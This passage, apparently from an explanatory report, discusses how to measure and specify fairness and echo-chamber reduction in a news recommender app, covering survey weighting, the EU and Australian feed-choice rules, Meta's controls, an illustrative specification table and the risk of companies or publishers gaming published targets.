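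The Dutch public broadcaster NPO already does something similar. It uses a mobile app to poll thousands of people a day about the public value of what they have watched, and its recommender uses the answers as a weight. But only people who chose a programme can rate it, whereas Meese and Herbertson's sample would include people who would never have opened the article. Asking about personal and public interest separately is also useful, because someone may skip a story about nursing home funding and still think it belongs on the front page, an opinion that clicks don't record.

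Meese and Herbertson had not yet run the survey when they presented the method in September 2025. They expected the usual survey problems, such as people giving the answer that sounds responsible. Using rated articles to predict scores for unrated ones is probably a bigger weakness. Headlines about a village flower show and a corrupt village treasurer could both name obscure people in neutral words, and the model would then score them similarly. The researchers plan to test the model's predictions on some of the rated articles, which should show how often this happens.

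Averages can also hide a minority's views. Suppose 50 people in a panel of 1,000 rate a report on Indigenous land rights 5 out of 5, and the other 950 rate it 2. The average is 2.15, so the story ranks below a celebrity trial that everyone rates 3. Meese and Herbertson want to prevent this by producing separate scores for people with different civic outlooks. Someone would then have to decide which score to use for each reader's page, and if all readers get the score of people like themselves, the page is personalised again.

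### Planning and reporting a fairness test

Six members of the Dagstuhl seminar wrote guidance on evaluating fairness. They recommend ways of working rather than formulas, because the right formula depends on the problem. They say that no system is fully fair, so a test supports a conclusion only about the specific problem it was designed to examine.

Researchers should first state the harm, give evidence that it matters and say whether they are describing a system or testing a change to it. They should also look at combinations of groups. A music service that promotes women might promote only Western women, and comparing women with men would not reveal this.

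Bauer and colleagues advise measuring both the part of the system that changed and the system's final output. If the news app's engineers double the number of small publishers among the candidate articles, readers may still see no difference, because the ranking step can put all the new publishers' articles last.

The group also warns against choosing data because they are easy to get. It cites US library guidelines under which cataloguers may not guess an author's gender from a name or photograph. They should use what the author has said, or the pronouns in an official biography that the author approved.

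The measure should suit what the system hands out. If one person's gain need not be another's loss, as with good recommendations for readers, a measure of the gap between groups creates a competition that need not exist. Bauer and colleagues point to an alternative that adds up the logarithms of each group's total benefit $U_g$:

$$\text{Score}=\sum_g\ln U_g$$

In the news app, 70% of city readers and 62% of country readers are satisfied. If the size of each group stays the same, raising the country figure by three percentage points adds 0.047 to the score, while raising the city figure by three points adds 0.042, so the engineers gain more by helping the group the app serves worse. Cutting satisfaction to 64% for city readers and 60% for country readers narrows the gap but lowers the score by 0.122.

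Before running the test, the researchers should ask the people they consulted whether the design captures their concern. Afterwards they should ask whether the results make sense, whether the results depend on an assumption and whether someone could improve the score without helping anyone. The published report should state the assumptions, the limits and what happened to the quality of the recommendations. It need not include the data, because a wrong gender label can hurt the person it describes even if it hardly changes an average.

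Bauer and colleagues see too little evidence to conclude that fairness generally reduces accuracy, but Burke and colleagues list studies that found such a trade-off. The news app's engineers should therefore measure any loss of accuracy on their own system. All this takes time, as another group at the seminar acknowledged, and the engineers Yan and colleagues interviewed had little time to work on fairness.

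### Letting each user choose

Lawmakers and companies increasingly try to avoid defining a good feed by letting each user choose one. In *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?*, Trattner (2026) summarises the European rules. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling (predicting a person's tastes from their data). A list of the most-read articles would meet this requirement, although it would do little for small publishers.

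Australia's Parliament went further on 25 November 2026, when it passed the Digital Duty of Care law. According to Channel 4 News' *Should social media algorithms be opt-in?* (2026), platforms will have to notify new and existing users and let them choose as their default either an algorithmic feed or one limited to accounts they follow. The communications minister, Anika Wells, told reporters that "it should be their choice, not big tech's choice", according to an Australian Government transcript.

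Many apps already have a tab for followed accounts but switch back to recommendations when reopened. Under the Australian law, the user's choice should persist. GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026) adds that the minister will set the detailed rules and that the government has announced a 12-month transition. It also reports that the choice determines which accounts supply the posts but not their order. A platform might still put the angriest posts from followed accounts first, unless the rules prevent it.

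Australian academics criticised the plan when the government published a draft in September. One objected, in Macquarie University's *Australia could switch off social media algorithms under new law*, that platforms would keep profiling people who turn off recommendations. Another told Scimex (2026) that an all-or-nothing choice doesn't suit people who want a few recommendations among the accounts they follow. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) thought the law's wider duty to keep users safe was unlikely to cover risks to democracy or media freedom, which are central to the European Act. If so, the law would address echo chambers mainly through individual choice. Switching to a feed of followed accounts has a limited effect because people still follow accounts the algorithm suggested earlier, as the experiment on X found.

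On 13 October 2026 Meta announced finer controls that let Facebook users describe in their own words what they want to see. A language model interprets the request, and recommendations can change within the same session. But Meta combines the request with its other signals, so users can't tell how long a request will keep affecting their recommendations if they later behave differently.

Such conflicts are common. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?* that Meta and other companies have repeatedly said that users claim to prefer a feed without an algorithm but then engage with it less. Lower engagement doesn't show that users were wrong about their preferences, because some may have wanted to scroll less. Trattner gives the example of a person who reads about an illness for two weeks because a friend is having tests. The friend turns out to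 be well, but the feed may keep showing content about the illness.

Trattner argues that an explicit instruction to pause or remove a topic should hold for its stated period unless the user changes it, while "show less" can adapt to behaviour. Behaviour should have some influence because people change their minds and forget their settings. If readers of the news app ask for less politics and then open a political column every morning, the app could prompt them to confirm that the instruction still applies. Outsiders can test fairly easily whether an app follows explicit instructions by checking whether an excluded topic comes back early.

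Even perfect controls would not settle what is fair to providers. Suppose a new local paper has 50 followers in an app with 10,000 readers. If 6,000 readers, including 30 of those followers, choose to see only publishers they follow, the paper's possible audience falls from 10,000 to 4,030. Each reader made a reasonable choice, and nobody decided that the paper should lose most of its possible audience. A reader who chooses to see only one side creates a similar problem for claim 4. The owners can respect that choice, but they can't count it as evidence that the app is less of an echo chamber.

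### The news app's specification

The table shows the owners' request as a specification, with claims 1 and 4 written out in full. All the numbers and reasons are illustrative. "Reached" means that an article was on a reader's screen for at least one second.

| | Fair to small publishers | Less of an echo chamber |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Too few readers ever see their work | Readers never meet the case against their own side |
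| People affected | Publishers with fewer than ten journalists and no larger owner, including any that left | Readers who open political articles every week, including any who left; a separate count for those who asked for less politics |
| Unit | Different readers reached by each article | Different readers reached by enough opposing articles in a week |
| Baseline | Larger publishers' new articles, counting near-duplicates once | All articles that reached the reader and argue a position on a political issue |
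| Measure | Small publishers' average reach per article, divided by larger publishers' | Share of readers for whom at least one in five of these articles opposed their side; fewer than five articles counts as a miss |
| Threshold and reason | At least 80%, because small publishers below that level left the app twice as often | At least 90% of readers; a citizen panel chose "one in five", and the other 10% allows for quiet weeks |
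| Guardrails | No fall in reach for rural or urban small publishers, or for the least-seen half; at most a 10% fall for larger publishers | No fall in the share who call the page worth opening, among city, country, left-leaning or right-leaning readers |
| Label errors | Check the staff and owners of 50 "small" publishers, correct the labels and recalculate | Check 400 "opposing" articles that readers saw; if 10% are wrong, raise "one in five" from 20% to 22% |
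| Outcome test | Small publishers that get the new rule first, chosen at random, gain more returning readers than those that wait | Readers who get the new page, chosen at random, explain the other side's case better in a quiz than those who keep the old one |
| Outside check | University researchers with access to the logs and their own test accounts, free to publish | The same |
| Review date | After 12 months, or sooner if the layout changes; the old limits apply until the owners publish new ones | The same |
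| Sign that the proxy has failed | Reach passes, but returning readers don't increase | The share passes, but quiz scores don't improve, or most readers never open an opposing article |

Stating the harm keeps the engineers from improving a number unrelated to the complaint. The people affected are defined to include those who left, so the app can't improve its score by driving them away. The ownership rule stops a newspaper group from splitting off a small title to qualify. The separate count stops the app from passing the test by persuading poorly served readers to switch politics off.

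Counting different readers stops the app from passing by showing an article to the same few people repeatedly, which the Meta settlement allowed. The one-second rule excludes articles at the bottom of a page that nobody scrolled down to. With the baselines, a publisher gains nothing by cutting one story into five, and match reports and recipes no longer count as disagreement.

If the average article from a small publisher reaches 4,200 readers and the average article from a larger publisher reaches 5,000, the first measure is 84% and passes. The second measure counts readers because an average across pages could hide those who see few or no opposing articles. If opposing articles make up 40% of what half the readers see and none of what the other half see, the average is still one in five. A reader with fewer than five such articles counts as a miss, so the app can't pass by removing politics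 from the page.

Writing down the reason for each threshold lets the next team judge whether the threshold still applies. For example, the owners could challenge the reason for the 80% threshold by arguing that publishers with few readers may have left because their work was poor.

The guardrails prevent levelling down. They differ for publishers and readers because publishers compete for limited attention, whereas serving one group of readers well need not make another worse off. Larger publishers will probably lose some reach, so the specification limits that loss. These comparisons should allow for chance variation in the surveys.

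The allowance for label errors stops mislabelled articles from filling the quota. If one in ten articles labelled "opposing" is mislabelled, the measured share must be 20% divided by 0.9, or about 22%, for the true share to be at least 20%. Checking a random sample of 400 articles labelled "opposing" gives the error rate to within about 3 percentage points. The sample must be drawn from articles that readers saw, because mislabelled articles may be ranked higher than correctly labelled ones.

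The outcome test checks whether readers are better informed, since a better page doesn't guarantee that they are. The test also needs enough readers. If quiz scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the engineers need about 1,600 readers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference. With 100 in each group, they would probably miss an improvement of that size.

The outside researchers need access to the logs because a reviewer who sees only the company's totals, like the one in Meta's case, can check the arithmetic but not the data. The review date keeps an old limit from applying indefinitely after the layout changes. The old limits stay in force in the meantime because a target that expires leaves outsiders uncertain, as Meta's did in June 2026. The owners write down what would count as failure before launch because they will later be reluctant to give up a measure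 that makes the app look good.

The other two claims need smaller changes. For claim 2, the owners could require that at least 65% of country readers say the page is worth opening, and that the figure for city readers stays at 70% or more. Claim 3 can keep its limit of 5 percentage points but should compare the page with what readers pick when the order is random.

Burke and colleagues also describe combining all the measures into one weighted score. That would make two versions of the app easier to compare, but a large gain for small publishers could offset a loss among country readers. The specification uses separate limits to prevent this.

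### Gaming and accountability

Once a target is published, people know what to exploit. A newspaper with nine journalists, for example, might hire freelancers instead of a tenth journalist. Burke and colleagues consider it an open question how platforms can share such measures with providers without encouraging manipulation. The company can also game the target, by meeting the 90% limit every week while always failing the same 10% of readers.

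Without a target, nobody can show that a company has failed. Meta, for example, hasn't published a limit for its voluntary system for job and credit advertisements. Similarly, if an app promises only to "support diverse views", nobody can show that it has broken its promise.

The lack of accountability is the more serious problem, because outsiders can often detect gaming by measuring something else, such as how many readers miss out every week. Secrecy also makes manipulation easier for the company, even though it makes it harder for publishers. The owners should therefore publish the definitions, limits and results, and give the details of the labelling software only to the outside researchers. The researchers can keep their quiz questions and test articles secret until each review is over, then replace them. Publishers won't be able to fully check why an article lost its place, so they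 need a way to appeal to the researchers. If the sign of failure appears, the owners have to report that the app has failed, even if every number is within its limit.
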